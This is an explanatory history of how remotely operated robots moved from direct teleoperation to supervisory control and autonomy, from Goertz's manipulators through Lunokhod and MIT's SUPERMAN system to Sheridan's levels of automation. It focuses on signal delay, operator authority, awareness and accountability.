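# How remotely operated robots gained autonomy, and what happened to human oversight

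## What remote control, supervision and autonomy mean

A remotely operated robot works in one place while the person in charge of it stays in another. People use such robots where going themselves would be dangerous, expensive or impossible. Three fields that depend on them are space exploration, underwater work such as inspecting pipelines or repairing oil wells, and explosive ordnance disposal (EOD), the military and police work of finding explosive devices and making them safe. In all three, operators directly controlled the movements of the early machines from a distance. Since the 1960s, engineers have handed some of the operator's decisions to onboard computers, much faster in some fields than in others. This has changed what the people in charge can decide, what they know about the remote site, and who is responsible for failures. The same issues now arise with AI agents, which are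 systems built on a language model that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps.

In teleoperation, or direct control, a person commands each movement of a distant machine and watches the result through its sensors. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described it as extending a person's ability to sense and handle things to a remote location. It requires at least artificial sensors, arms and hands, a vehicle to carry them, and a two-way communication channel.

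Supervisory control puts a computer between the person and the machine. MIT researchers defined it in 1978 as an arrangement in which a machine with sensors, actuators and a computer can make decisions and control itself for short periods under restricted conditions. A person monitors the machine from a distance and occasionally operates it directly or reprograms it. The name comes from the workplace, where a supervisor tells a subordinate what to achieve and within what limits, checks on progress, and steps in when the work goes wrong. The person and the computer can divide decisions in many ways, which *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) ranked on a scale of ten levels of automation. In assisted control, a later variety, the robot works out a movement that the operator then chooses, approves or corrects.

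Direct and supervisory control also differ in what information the operator receives. *Superman* (Brooks and Sheridan, 1979) explains that under direct control, the operator's signals go straight to the remote arm and the sensor readings come straight back. Under supervisory control, the operator sends a short coded instruction, and a computer at the remote site interprets it, handles the details and relays only the information a supervisor is thought to need. The operator therefore has less work to do but also receives less raw information.

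Autonomy is the range of decisions a machine makes on its own. The term is clear only for a stated task and period. In *Human-Machine Interfaces for Subsea Telerobotics*, Abdullah, Blow and colleagues (2024) give the example of an operator who orders an underwater vehicle to hover. The operator decides where it hovers and why, while the vehicle uses its motion and depth sensors to correct its own drift. The vehicle is therefore autonomous in keeping still for as long as the order stands.

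### One valve, turned three ways

Offshore oil companies use valves on the seabed to control the flow from a well, relieve pressure or let in chemicals. Under direct control, a pilot on a ship opens a valve with a remotely operated vehicle (ROV), an underwater robot that usually hangs on a cable. The pilot brings the vehicle up to the panel, lines up the gripper, closes it on the handle and turns. The pilot makes every choice, including whether to push harder when the handle sticks. Abdullah and colleagues note that pilots still prefer to move the arm one joint at a time for delicate or risky jobs.

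Thurston Brooks, then a master's student under Sheridan, wrote a program that did part of this job under supervisory control. The operator steers the robot's hand to the valve and presses a button, and the computer records the position. The computer then runs a list of commands that the operator entered beforehand. It grips the handle with a set force, rotates the hand 180 degrees and checks the twisting force at the wrist. If the force is below a threshold, the valve is still turning, so the computer lets go, returns the hand to the starting position and takes another half turn. If the force is above the threshold, the computer treats the valve as fully open, releases it and displays a message that it is open. The program measures all positions relative to the hand's starting position, so it works on a valve at any angle. The operator can take over at any time by pulling on the control arm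 or pressing a stop button.

The operator still picks the valve and sets the force threshold, but no longer judges after each half turn whether to go on. That now depends only on whether the force exceeds the threshold. A valve that seized halfway would also push the force over the threshold, and the operator would get the same message.

Brooks and Sheridan compared the program with four kinds of manual control. The best was a control arm that moved the remote arm in the same way and pushed back on the operator's hand, and the most awkward was a set of switches. With one camera view, the program was faster than all four. With two views, it was faster than only the more awkward ones. The program also clearly reduced errors, which in this task were collisions. The evidence is thin, however. Only one person did the valve trials, apparently Brooks himself, who had more than 200 hours of practice.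 He also calculated the times for the supervised version instead of running it separately, by adding the computer's fixed running time to the time he had needed to reach the valve by hand. But the conditions favoured manual control, since there was no signal delay and the view was clear.

An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) has no cable and runs on its own program. In *Toward persistent autonomous intervention in a subsea panel*, Palomeras, Carrera and colleagues (2015) put an AUV called Girona 500 in a water tank with a panel of valves for 2 hours and 37 minutes. They had specified 16 valve settings in advance, each with an angle and a deadline, and had taught the vehicle the movement by steering it through demonstrations. During the run, the vehicle looked for the panel, planned its actions and, after a failed turn, calculated whether it had time to try again. The researchers made the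 task harder by moving the panel, blocking valves and generating a current.

The vehicle achieved 10 of the 16 settings, and 72% of its 33 attempts to turn a valve succeeded. It correctly reported four of the six failures, two as blocked valves and two as missed deadlines. In the other two, its vision software misread the angle of a valve and the vehicle falsely reported success. A supervisor relying only on those reports would have had no reason to doubt them. The researchers helped once, moving the panel into the camera's view when the vehicle could not find it.

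Even in the autonomous version, people chose the goals, the deadlines and the movements to imitate. Outside the laboratory they do more. *A Switching Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Strategy*, a recent engineering paper on underwater robot arms, describes remote operation as still the norm for jobs such as opening and closing valves.

The description in *A Switching Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Strategy for Safe Collision Handling* (2026) applies to work that needs physical contact, which requires finer control than surveys such as seafloor mapping.

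A single job can mix these arrangements. Brooks's operator steers the arm by hand, lets the program run and then takes back control. Sheridan called it simplistic to frame the matter as humans versus robots. The claim that robots have moved steadily from teleoperation toward autonomy is contested, and the historian David Mindell has argued against it. In the November 2026 revision of their review, Abdullah and colleagues cite a figure of over 75% for the share of subsea deployments that still use teleoperation.

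### Delay, bandwidth and a narrow view

How much an operator can do by hand depends heavily on the link to the robot. Delay is the easiest limit to calculate. The relevant delay is the round trip, because the operator has to wait for a command to reach the robot and then for a picture of its effect to come back.

Radio signals travel at the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second. For a bomb disposal robot 300 metres away, the round trip takes two millionths of a second. A signal takes 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, according to Space Odyssey Hub's online calculator, or 2.6 seconds there and back. The distance to Mars varies from 55.7 to 401 million km as the two planets move around the Sun, according to the Canadian Space Agency's *Planet Mars in numbers*, so a round trip takes from just over 6 minutes to just under 45 minutes. NASA uses a looser range of 4 to 24 minutes one way for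 its Perseverance rover.

Radio waves fade within a short distance in seawater, so an underwater vehicle without a cable has to communicate by sound, which is about 200,000 times slower than light. At 1,500 metres per second, a typical speed in seawater, a signal takes 4 seconds to travel 3 km down and back, longer than a radio signal takes to reach the Moon and return.

| Robot and link | Distance | Signal time there and back |
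|---|---|---|
| Bomb disposal robot, radio | 300 m | 2 millionths of a second |
| Underwater vehicle, fibre-optic cable | 3 km | about 30 millionths of a second |
| Underwater vehicle, sound | 3 km | about 4 seconds |
| Robot on the Moon, radio | about 384,000 km | about 2.6 seconds |
| Robot on Mars, radio | 55.7 to 401 million km | roughly 6 to 44 minutes |

A cable removes the delay, but it is heavy, drags in the water, and ties the vehicle to an expensive ship. These drawbacks are a large part of the case for autonomous underwater vehicles (AUVs).

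These figures are minimums. In November 1999 Imaida, Yokokohji and colleagues controlled a robot arm on a Japanese satellite from the ground, as they describe in *Ground–Space Bilateral Teleoperation of ETS-VII Robot Arm by Direct Bilateral Coupling* (2004). The satellite was in Earth orbit, where the travel time of light would cause almost no delay, yet the signal's round trip took about seven seconds. Penin and Matsumoto, in *Teleoperation With Time Delay*, give the same figure as typical for robots in Earth orbit. Relays and signal processing can evidently add far more delay than distance does.

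With a delay of a few seconds, an operator can still work slowly by hand, making a small movement and waiting to see the result. The delay to Mars is too long to control anything that happens quickly this way. When the Curiosity rover landed in 2012, news of each event took more than 13 minutes to reach Earth, according to ESA's *Spacecraft event time vs. Earth receive time*. Operators of distant spacecraft therefore send a command sequence, a list of instructions sent in one batch that the robot carries out before anyone sees the result.

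Bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry per second, is a separate limit. In 1979, Brooks and Sheridan put it at 30,000 bits per second for a sound link, 300,000 for a coaxial cable and 3 million for an optical one. By their estimate, a coarse grey picture of 128 by 128 pixels would take two seconds to transmit by sound. From a depth of 1,600 metres, the operator would also wait one second for the first bit to arrive. Short coded commands need far less capacity than continuous steering with live video, which was one of their arguments for supervisory control. On Mars, the timing of transmissions is also limited. Perseverance sends 99.9% of its science data through orbiters that pass overhead, according to JPL, the NASA laboratory that runs the rover, so the operators have to wait for a pass to get most of their information.

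A camera's narrow view makes a robot harder to operate even when the link has almost no delay, as with a bomb disposal robot. Engineers compare the view to looking through a soda straw. An ordinary camera shows only a small part of the scene, with little sense of depth. Sheridan observed that operators easily lose track of where the remote arm is, which way it points and how fast it is moving. If there are several cameras, operators have to switch between them and combine the views in their heads. Underwater, the view is even worse because particles in the water reflect light from the vehicle's lamps back into the lens.

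### Authority, awareness and accountability

Three questions help to compare such different machines. The first is how much authority the operator has, meaning which decisions a person can make, veto or reverse in practice. The pilot of an ROV can stop the arm in the middle of a turn. Abdullah and colleagues report that an AUV's operator can usually only start or abort a mission, ask for its status, and intervene at critical moments. An operator on Earth may be authorized to stop a Mars rover, but that authority is of little use in an emergency, because the order can take over 22 minutes to arrive and the picture that prompted it may already be just as old when the order is sent.

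Researchers use the term "situational awareness" for an operator's knowledge of what is going on. The usual definition comes from a 1995 paper by Mica Endsley, a specialist in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* summarises the concept in three parts: perceiving the things around one, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they are likely to do next. An operator at a subsea panel has to see that the handle has stopped, understand whether the valve is open or jammed, and foresee what will happen if the arm keeps pushing. These can fail separately, so an operator who sees the handle clearly may still misjudge whether the valve is jammed.

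Accountability concerns who must explain a failure and bear its consequences, both formally and in practice. A false report of success did no harm in the Girona tank, but on a working oil well the blame could fall on the supervisor who accepted the report, the engineers who wrote the vision software, or the company that decided nobody needed to look at the valve.

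## 1945 to 1973: direct control and the problem of signal delay

Modern remote manipulation came out of nuclear research, where staff had to handle radioactive material inside shielded rooms (hot cells) without entering them. Raymond Goertz, an engineer at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, developed manipulator arms for this work. Sheridan dates the first of these to about 1945, while teaching slides from Stanford University give 1948.

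Goertz explained in *Human Factors in Design of Remote-Handling Equipment* that an arm needs three independent motions to position an object, three to turn it to any angle, and a seventh to grip it. Argonne's electric manipulator of the late 1940s had a separate switch or knob for each motion, and operators worked largely by trial and error. The wrist control was especially confusing because the same movement twisted the wrist in the opposite direction once the arm had swung round to face the other way.

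Goertz's team then replaced the switches with a second arm. The operator held a control arm, and a remote arm inside the cell copied its movements. Goertz called the two arms master and slave. Matching the arms' direction mattered much more than matching their position. Operators had no trouble when the team placed the remote arms higher, lower or further to one side than the control arms. But when the angles of the control and remote arms differed by about 30 degrees, operators took considerably longer, because they tended to make a wrong movement first and then correct it.

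### How the arms returned force

The linkage between the arms worked in both directions, which engineers call bilateral control. In the mechanical version, tapes and cables connected the two arms through the wall of the cell. If the remote arm hit an obstacle, the control arm stopped too, and the operator felt the resistance. Goertz thought this feedback was essential because handling an object always involves collisions, starting with the grip itself. An arm turning a crank, for example, has to give way sideways as it pushes, because the handle travels in a circle. A rigid arm would strain against the crank, and Goertz warned that a rigid arm working on a spacecraft could easily puncture the spacecraft's skin.

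The mechanical linkage also tied the arm to the wall. Goertz's electric version used two motors for each joint, one on the control arm and one on the remote arm. A sensor measured any difference in angle between the two joints, and an amplifier turned that difference into power for both motors. The remote motor drove its joint toward the control joint's position, while the control motor pulled back with an equal and opposite torque. In free movement the difference stayed small, and the operator felt mainly the system's friction and inertia. When something blocked the remote arm, the difference grew and the control arm pushed harder against the operator's hand. Goertz found that the coupling had to be fairly stiff, because a springy one kept the operator from feeling brief forces such as a light knock.

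Because only an electric cable connected the arms, an operator watching by closed-circuit television could in principle sit any distance away. But the electric arms spread slowly. *Man-Machine Interface Issues in Space Telerobotics*, a later JPL paper, describes mechanical coupling as still standard practice in the nuclear industry.

Even the good mechanical arms were slow. Goertz cited measurements by the Aerospace Medical Laboratory in which a job took about eight times as long with one of them, Argonne's Model 8, as with bare hands. He thought this optimistic, because the testers had chosen jobs that the arm could do. He estimated that the switch-operated manipulator was about ten times slower than the Model 8. At those rates, a ten-second job by hand would take 80 seconds with the Model 8 and over 13 minutes with switches.

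The operator of a Model 8 nevertheless had full authority over the task. No computer interpreted the movements, and the operator could change any of them at once, within the arm's reach and strength. Awareness was also good, since the operator saw and felt the result of each movement immediately. But the operator felt less than a person with a hand in the cell would, because the machines returned only the overall force on an arm. Sheridan distinguishes this from touch, the pattern of pressure on the skin that lets a person feel where an edge is. The weight and friction of the arms also masked light contacts.

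### Moving, stopping and waiting

All this depended on an immediate response. When engineers began planning remote work on the Moon, they had to consider responses that came seconds late. McCandlish (1967) wrote in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* that earlier researchers had supposed delay would make remote manipulation impossible.

William Ferrell tested this at MIT for a doctoral thesis under Sheridan, *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (Ferrell, 1964). He used a simple manipulator that could only move in two directions and grip. In one set of trials, he and Sheridan had people pick up a small block with delays of 1.0, 2.1 and 3.2 seconds. In a 1965 article with the same title, Ferrell reported that most operators adopted the same strategy without being told to. They made a movement without seeing its effect, stopped, waited for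 the delayed result, and made the next movement. Ferrell called this "move-and-wait". The task took longer, but people could still do it accurately.

The strategy also made the time predictable. In simplified form, Ferrell's model is

T = t₀ + N × (tᵣ + t_d)

Here T is the time to complete the task, t₀ is the time it takes without delay, N is the number of waits, and t_d is the round-trip delay. The formula includes the operator's reaction time, tᵣ, because the operator has to react to each new picture before moving again. Ferrell set tᵣ at 0.2 seconds.

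A task that takes 20 seconds without delay and needs 10 waits would take 20 + 10 × 2.8 = 48 seconds with the Moon's round-trip delay of 2.6 seconds. With a 40-minute delay, which is within the range for Mars, it would take about 6.7 hours. *A Brief Survey of Telerobotic Time Delay Mitigation* (Farajiparvar, Ying and Pandya, 2020) gives a fuller version of the formula that adds one more delay at the end, presumably for the operator to see that the final grasp has worked. That raises the totals to about 51 seconds and 7.3 hours.

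In the Mars case, the work itself still takes only 20 seconds. Working twice as fast would save 10 seconds, while eliminating one wait would save 40 minutes. More precise tasks require more waits. Ferrell measured a task's difficulty as the logarithm of the ratio of the distance moved to the permitted final error. He found that the number of waits increased linearly with difficulty, so each halving of the permitted error adds the same number of waits. In 1967, Ferrell and Sheridan proposed supervisory control for long delays.

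Ferrell's manipulator was much simpler than a working arm, so James Black, another of Sheridan's students, repeated the test on an electric arm from Argonne with the full set of motions. *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970) describes how he created the delay with two video recorders. The first recorded the camera's picture, and the tape then ran 26.25 inches to the second, which played it back 3.5 seconds later. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and fitted a plate over a peg, in 360 trials, some with the delay and some without.

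All three students adopted move-and-wait without being told to. Their tasks took roughly ten times as long with the delay, although Black notes that this ratio was a coincidence of the delay he chose. Time again rose in line with the number of waits. Final positioning suffered most. Without delay, the students had made up for the poor depth in the television picture by moving the object quickly back and forth around its target until it looked right. With a 3.5-second delay they could not do this, and often lowered the peg in front of or behind the hole.

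Waiting was also physically hard, because the students had to hold the control arm still for 3.5 seconds at a time, and even their breathing could shift it enough to spoil a precise alignment. The study had only three subjects, all young and briefly trained, so it provides little evidence about how well an experienced operator would do. It does show that Ferrell's result was not limited to his simple machine.

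People also adopt the move-and-wait strategy at much shorter delays. In *Quantifying the effects of delays on telerobotic surgical operability*, many participants using a surgical robot began to do so at delays of 200 to 300 milliseconds. The nuclear operators interviewed for *Elicitation of trustworthiness requirements for highly dexterous teleoperation systems with signal latency* noticed no delay in their normal work, because engineers had designed it out, but they expected to fall back on small moves and pauses if one appeared.

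### Why delayed force feedback becomes unstable

The students sometimes pressed the remote arm so hard against the table that it could not slide, and they could not feel this because Black had switched off the arm's force feedback. Restoring the feedback would not have been a simple fix. Sheridan reports that theory and experiment had both shown that continuous force feedback to the hand on the controls does not work with a delay.

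If an operator on Earth pushes a robot arm on the Moon toward a wall, the operator feels nothing for more than a second after the arm touches it, and keeps pushing. The force that then reaches the operator is much larger than a light touch would have produced, and it throws the operator's hand back. The arm copies this movement and leaves the wall. The operator still feels the delayed force for a while and retreats further than necessary. When the force disappears, the operator's hand moves forward and the arm strikes the wall again.

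A little mathematics shows how the force can end up pushing the wrong way. A stiff surface acts like a spring, and pushes back in proportion to how far the hand has moved into it. With a round-trip delay T, the force on the hand at time t is

F(t) = −k × x(t − T)

where x is the position of the hand and k is the stiffness. The minus sign means that the force opposes the movement. Now let the hand swing back and forth steadily. If the delay is exactly half the time of one full swing, the hand is on the opposite side by the time the force arrives, so x(t − T) equals −x(t). The two minus signs cancel, and the force pushes the hand further in the direction it has already gone. With the Moon's delay this happens for a swing lasting 5.2 seconds. Shorter delays can also feed the swing, because the late push gives the hand more energy than it put in. Whether the swings grow or die out depends on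 the stiffness and on how firmly the operator resists. The stiffness that Goertz needed for a clear sense of touch therefore makes matters worse when there is a delay.

An operator can avoid the oscillation by moving and then waiting, instead of reacting continuously. Sheridan also suggested returning force to the operator only briefly, when it was unexpected or large, and making the arm respond less to the hand during that time. Delay severely limits force feedback but does not rule it out. Control engineers have since developed ways to keep such systems stable, and Imaida and colleagues coupled hand and arm in both directions over their satellite link.

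### CURV and the bomb off Palomares

Undersea robots avoided the signal delay because a cable connected them to their operators. The US Navy built the Cable-controlled Underwater Recovery Vehicle (CURV) in the early 1960s to retrieve practice torpedoes from the seabed off California. It was an open frame with propellers, lights, sonar, television cameras and a claw, and its pilots controlled it from a ship above.

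On 17 January 1966 an American B-52 bomber collided with its refuelling aircraft over Palomares in southern Spain. Seven airmen died. Three of the bomber's four hydrogen bombs fell on land, where the conventional explosives in two of them went off and scattered plutonium. The fourth fell into the Mediterranean with its parachute attached. The crew of *Alvin*, a small crewed submersible, found it in mid-March on a steep underwater slope. The line broke during an attempt to lift it later that month, and the bomb slid deeper. The crew found it again on 2 April, at a depth of more than 850 metres.

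The Navy then sent down CURV, which it had modified to dive below its original depth limit. The pilots attached two lines to the parachute. As they tried to attach a third, CURV became tangled in the fabric. The task force raised the vehicle and the bomb together and brought the bomb aboard a ship on 7 April.

The pilots could respond immediately to what the cameras showed, but CURV still became entangled. A camera shows only part of a loose parachute, and the water moves the rest. CURV had no crew to endanger, whereas the same accident could have trapped the people inside *Alvin*.

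### Driving the Lunokhod rovers

The Soviet Union could not avoid signal delay when it drove two rovers on the Moon. Lunokhod 1 landed in November 1970 and drove about 10.5 km in about ten months. Lunokhod 2 landed in January 1973 and drove about 39 km in four months, a distance later measured from orbital photographs. Crews of five operated the rovers from a control centre in Crimea. The commander directed the work, the driver steered, and the navigator worked out the rover's position and route. The flight engineer monitored its systems, and a fifth person kept the rover's narrow-beam antenna pointed at Earth.

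Move-and-wait is harder to use for driving than for stacking blocks, because a rover keeps rolling until someone stops it. Adams (1961) had studied a similar difficulty in *An Investigation of the Effects of the Time Lag* by asking people to follow a moving target through a delay. The fastest part of the target's motion repeated every 3.75 seconds. A delay as long as the round-trip signal time to the Moon would put an operator more than two thirds of a cycle behind it.

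The crews also had no moving video. The navigation cameras sent still pictures, and on Lunokhod 2 each new picture took between 3.2 and 21.1 seconds, depending on the setting. At 1 km/h, a rover travels about 0.7 metres during the signal's round trip, but 0.9 metres between pictures at the fastest setting and almost 6 metres at the slowest. The wait for a new picture could therefore delay the driver's view of events more than the signal's travel time did.

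In McCandlish's 1967 simulation, operators used a pair of computer-drawn fingers to put a block in a hole, and seeing the scene only intermittently did not seem to make them worse at it. He suggested that a low-capacity picture link might be enough for remote manipulation. But the block in his simulation moved only when the operator moved it, whereas a Lunokhod could reach a crater before its driver received the next picture.

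Driving the rover was a considerable strain because the driver had to remember the last picture, estimate how far the rover had moved since, and steer by that estimate. The crews worked in shifts of about two hours. Lunokhod 2 was somewhat easier to drive because it sent pictures more often and had an extra camera, mounted higher, that gave a better view of the ground ahead.

Contact with Lunokhod 2 ended on 11 May 1973, after the rover overheated. Alexander Basilevsky, a geologist who worked on the mission, later said that it drove into a crater and that its open lid, which carried the solar panel, touched the crater wall and picked up soil. When the crew closed the lid, the soil fell onto the radiator that cooled the rover. Lunar soil insulates well, so the rover overheated. Part of the crew's error was failing to realise, from a few pictures and instrument readings, that soil on the lid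 would become a cooling problem once the lid was shut.

### Who decided and who answered

In the hot cell, designers and installers shared responsibility for some of the operator's errors. The operator was easy to blame for a dropped container because one person chose and carried out every movement. But Goertz found that a wrist control that reversed itself, or an arm set 30 degrees out of line, led competent people to make wrong movements.

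At Palomares, the CURV pilots decided how to approach the parachute, but the task force's commander, Rear Admiral William Guest, decided whether to lift the bomb. He answered to his superiors in the Navy for the recovery, including the failed lift in March. The US government took responsibility for the crash itself, paying claims from local people and shipping contaminated soil to the United States.

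Authority over the Lunokhods was more divided. The driver steered, but the commander could overrule the driver, and both relied on the navigator's estimate of where the rover was. Sensors also stopped the rover automatically if it tilted too far. The Soviet authorities announced in June 1973 that Lunokhod 2's programme was over, but they did not explain the accident in the crater. The public learned about it from participants many years later.

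## 1967 to 1982: supervisory control and the levels of automation

Ferrell's formula showed that most of the time lost to delay was spent waiting, so remote work would go faster if the operator waited less often. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed reducing the waits by letting a computer at the remote site make limited decisions itself while a person supervised it from a distance. Their article appeared in IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, and its summary mentioned the ocean depths as well as outer space. They also presented the idea that year at a NASA conference, under the title *Supervisory control of manipulation*.

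Ferrell and Sheridan's proposal split one control loop into two. A control loop is a repeated cycle of measuring, comparing the result with the goal, and correcting. Under direct control the loop runs through the operator, so every correction has to wait for signals to travel from the robot to the operator and back. The proposal put a fast loop at the robot, where the computer reads the sensors and corrects the movement at once. A slower loop connects the computer to the person, who sends goals and receives reports.

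If an arm on the Moon moving at 10 cm per second touches a rock, it keeps pushing for at least 2.6 seconds before an operator on Earth can stop it, long enough to travel 26 cm in free space. A computer beside the arm that checks the force a hundred times a second can stop it within about a millimetre. Fast automatic reactions also help when there is no communication delay, because a gripper can drop an object before a person can respond.

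The slow loop saves time because one instruction can cover many movements. By Ferrell's formula, a 20-second task with 10 waits takes 48 seconds with the Moon's delay and 6.7 hours with a 40-minute delay. With only one wait, it takes about 23 seconds and about 40 minutes, respectively. The shorter times assume that the computer works as fast as the person and succeeds the first time. If it fails, the operator finds out only when the report arrives, and a second attempt takes another round trip.

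### The supervisor's work

Sheridan eventually divided the supervisor's work into five functions. The supervisor plans what the machine should do, teaches it by entering instructions, monitors it as it works, intervenes when something goes wrong or the job is finished, and learns from the experience to plan better next time. Intervening is the only one of the five that resembles the old job of moving the arm.

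Brooks and Sheridan's 1979 report gave an earlier list with a different ending, in which the supervisor plans, teaches, monitors, corrects and then trusts the subordinates to do as directed. The report also quotes Sheridan on how people and robots divide the work: engineers automate what they understand, and "we hope the human supervisor will take care of what we don't understand". The supervisor therefore gets the hardest cases, often after the computer has started on them.

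Sheridan and his student William Verplank also distinguished between sharing control and trading it. In shared control, the person and the computer work on the same task at the same time. An operator might move a container of liquid while the computer keeps it level. In traded control, they take turns being in charge of the whole task.

Brooks and Sheridan therefore concluded that during sharing, the operator should be able to forget the computer and concentrate on the task. A trade should be impossible to miss, because an operator who overlooks one may wait for a computer that has already stopped. Their system jerked the control arm slightly whenever it returned control to the operator.

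### How SUPERMAN removed a nut

That system was SUPERMAN, short for supervisory manipulation, and it included the valve program that Brooks wrote. It used an electric arm from Argonne and a minicomputer, which the laboratory called Murphy, with 64 kilobytes of memory. Operators programmed it from a box of buttons and a dial, mostly by moving the arm and recording its position.

To teach it to take a nut off a bolt, the operator went through these steps:

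1. Declare that all positions are relative to the place where the hand starts.
2. Put the remote hand on the nut, press a button to record the position, and set the gripping force with the dial.
3. Turn the hand 180 degrees and record that position too.
4. Enter a short pull away from the bolt.
5. Enter a test of the force during the pull. If it exceeds 100 units on the system's scale, the nut is still attached.
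6. For that case, tell the computer to undo the pull, open the hand and go back for another half turn. Otherwise, the program ends with the nut in the hand.

A second program moved the hand over a box, opened the hand and brought it back. This program used absolute positions because the box never moved. The operator could join the two programs and save them under one button. After that, the operator could remove a nut by steering the hand to it and pressing the button.

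Relative positions made the program work at any angle, like the one for the valve. Let P₀ be the hand's recorded position and orientation on the original nut, and P₁ its position after the half turn, both written as matrices. The computer stores the movement between them:

D = P₀⁻¹ × P₁

When the operator places the hand on a new nut at Q₀, the computer calculates the matching end point:

Q₁ = Q₀ × D

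The computer therefore needs no camera to find the nut. Brooks and Sheridan considered image processing too complicated, unreliable and expensive to be useful for many years, so they left that job to the operator. But any error in placing the hand carries over into every later position.

The force test replaces a judgement that an operator would make by feel, and it can be wrong. A hand that had slipped off the nut would meet little resistance when it pulled, just as it would with a free nut, and the computer would then open an empty hand over the box. Brooks's program for screwing in a bolt made more checks. It treated high resistance during the first turn as a sign of crossed threads. After that turn it pulled back gently, and if the bolt came away easily, the threads had not caught. It tightened the bolt only after the bolt had passed both checks. Each possible failure needed its own test,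 which someone had to think of beforehand.

As a general safeguard against unexpected contact, the computer monitored the force on every joint. If a force became excessive, the computer backed the arm away, sounded a rapid series of beeps and displayed a warning. It then waited for the operator to continue or stop.

The operator in these experiments knew what the computer was doing because the screen showed the program, with a marker moving from line to line. But a saved button let an operator run a program that someone else had written. If the arm then dropped the nut, the fault might lie with the person who placed the hand or the person who had chosen the force limit weeks before.

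### Taking back control

Besides the stop button, SUPERMAN had a red panic button that cut the power. The most natural way to interrupt a program was to pull on the control arm, but that arm stayed frozen while the program moved the remote arm, so their positions no longer matched. Because the control arm commanded a position, reconnecting the two at once would have made the remote arm jump to match it. Pilots who override an autopilot do not have this problem, because an aircraft's stick commands a rate of change, so they can disengage the autopilot and push.

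Brooks and Sheridan rejected the idea of making the control arm follow the remote arm throughout, because some of the movements were too complicated for a person to follow by hand. Instead, they created a takeover state. When the operator took over, the computer kept the difference between the arms as an offset, so neither arm jumped. It then gradually reduced the offset to zero while the operator worked. Holding down the stop button made this faster. The operator could not leave the takeover state until the arms matched.

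The offset had to be removed because, as Goertz had found, operators tend to make wrong movements when their hand points one way and the remote hand points another. Brooks and Sheridan cited a report that people could compensate for a rotation of 30 degrees but did badly beyond 45. Removing the offset too quickly would also interfere, since the remote arm would drift as the operator tried to steer it. Brooks and Sheridan chose the speed by asking two test subjects what felt comfortable.

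The same two people then took part in a simulated emergency. They watched the arm move a pen along a random path, took control if it entered a marked circle, and steered it around an imaginary wall as quickly and accurately as they could. Control by position, even with the shrinking offset, was about two seconds faster on average than control by joystick. With the joystick, their average distance from the ideal path reached 3.5 inches for one subject and 7.2 for the other, and rose sharply after abrupt changes such as the takeover. Brooks and Sheridan thought these errors were too large to come from the equipment alone and attributed them partly to reaction time, even though the subjects were expecting an emergency and had nothing else to watch.

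### Manual against supervisory control

The valve trials were part of a larger comparison with the same four manual methods: switches, a joystick, and a control arm with or without force feedback. In *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, Brooks and Sheridan describe six tasks chosen to resemble underwater work. Subjects fetched a tool from a rack, put it back, removed a nut, sorted 13 blocks into two buckets, turned a valve, and dug up plastic beads with a shovel. They did each task five times per condition, with one camera view and with two.

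Seven people took part, though no more than three did any one task. Besides Brooks, there were four people with about 20 hours of practice each and two with only three. The full design called for 1,120 runs. Brooks and Sheridan reduced this to 680, partly by calculating the supervised times for the nut as they did for the valve. They divided the time for a supervised task into two parts:

T = tᵢ + tₚ

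Here tᵢ is the time the operator takes to bring the hand to the right place, and tₚ is the computer's running time. The operator only had to press a button to fetch a tool, because the tool rack did not move, so tᵢ was close to zero.

| Task | Manual methods slower than supervisory control |
|---|---|
| Fetch a tool | All except the arm with force feedback |
| Return a tool | All except the arm with force feedback |
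| Remove a nut | All except the arm with force feedback |
| Sort blocks | Switches and joystick only |
| Dig | Switches and joystick only |
| Turn a valve, one view | All four |
| Turn a valve, two views | Only the more awkward ones |

Most of these jobs were short. Fetching a tool or removing a nut took about two minutes or less on average, even with the switches. The benefit was greatest for fetching and returning tools, where the operator had least to decide. Untrained people gained more than trained ones.

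Brooks and Sheridan concluded that supervisory control improved on every manual method except the control arm with force feedback, which was slightly faster but led to more errors. Their results do not quite support this, because the control arm without force feedback was also faster than supervisory control for sorting and digging. Supervisory control reduced errors in almost every comparison, but it introduced a new kind of error in which subjects sorting blocks pressed the wrong button and the robot arm delivered a block to the wrong bucket.

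The times also didn't include writing the programs. If a program takes P seconds to write and each use saves s seconds over manual work, it takes P/s uses to recover the writing time. A program that took ten minutes to write and saved 20 seconds per use would need 30 uses. For a job that comes up only once, manual work with a good control arm could easily be faster.

Brooks and Sheridan had planned to test signal delays and slow pictures, which they expected to favor supervisory control, but they ran out of time. Although they had not set out to measure fatigue or boredom, they noticed afterwards that both had made subjects need rest between manual runs, while the supervised trials had run back to back without complaints.

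Hill and Bliss, at the Stanford Research Institute, tested a supervisory control system with and without a three-second delay, and it had an advantage in both conditions. The system offered three increasingly automatic levels of control, and at the highest, novices could write programs in a readable language. *Supervisory control of remote manipulation* is a preliminary evaluation of another system that traded control. It also reports shorter times and a preference for the system over manual control.

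The US Navy soon used the MIT results. In *Development of an Underwater Manipulator for Use on a Free-Swimming Unmanned Submersible*, Bosse and Heckman (1980) describe an electric arm that could handle eight pounds in water, intended for a vehicle without a cable. Only a low-capacity sound link would connect operator and arm, so the operator could not steer the arm continuously. They cited the MIT experiments as evidence that supervisory control was more efficient than most manual methods, and predicted that its advantage would be larger over a poor link. They had so far tested the arm only in a laboratory. Their plan also required the vehicle's computer to detect when it should stop for help, which is difficult for a program that relies on one force reading.

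### The ten levels

Sheridan and Verplank had meanwhile set out their scale of ten levels in a 1978 report. The scale was a small part of the report, a 188-page review of undersea remote control that covered sensors, programming languages and operator performance. Many later readers know the scale from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, a paper from 2000 in which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens made several changes to the wording. The table paraphrases both versions.

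| Level | 1978 original | 2000 version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job up to handing it to the computer to carry out | The computer gives no help |
| 2 | The computer helps to work out the options | The computer offers a full set of options |
| 3 | The computer helps to work out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow | The computer narrows the options to a few |
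| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not do it | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and does it if the person approves | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
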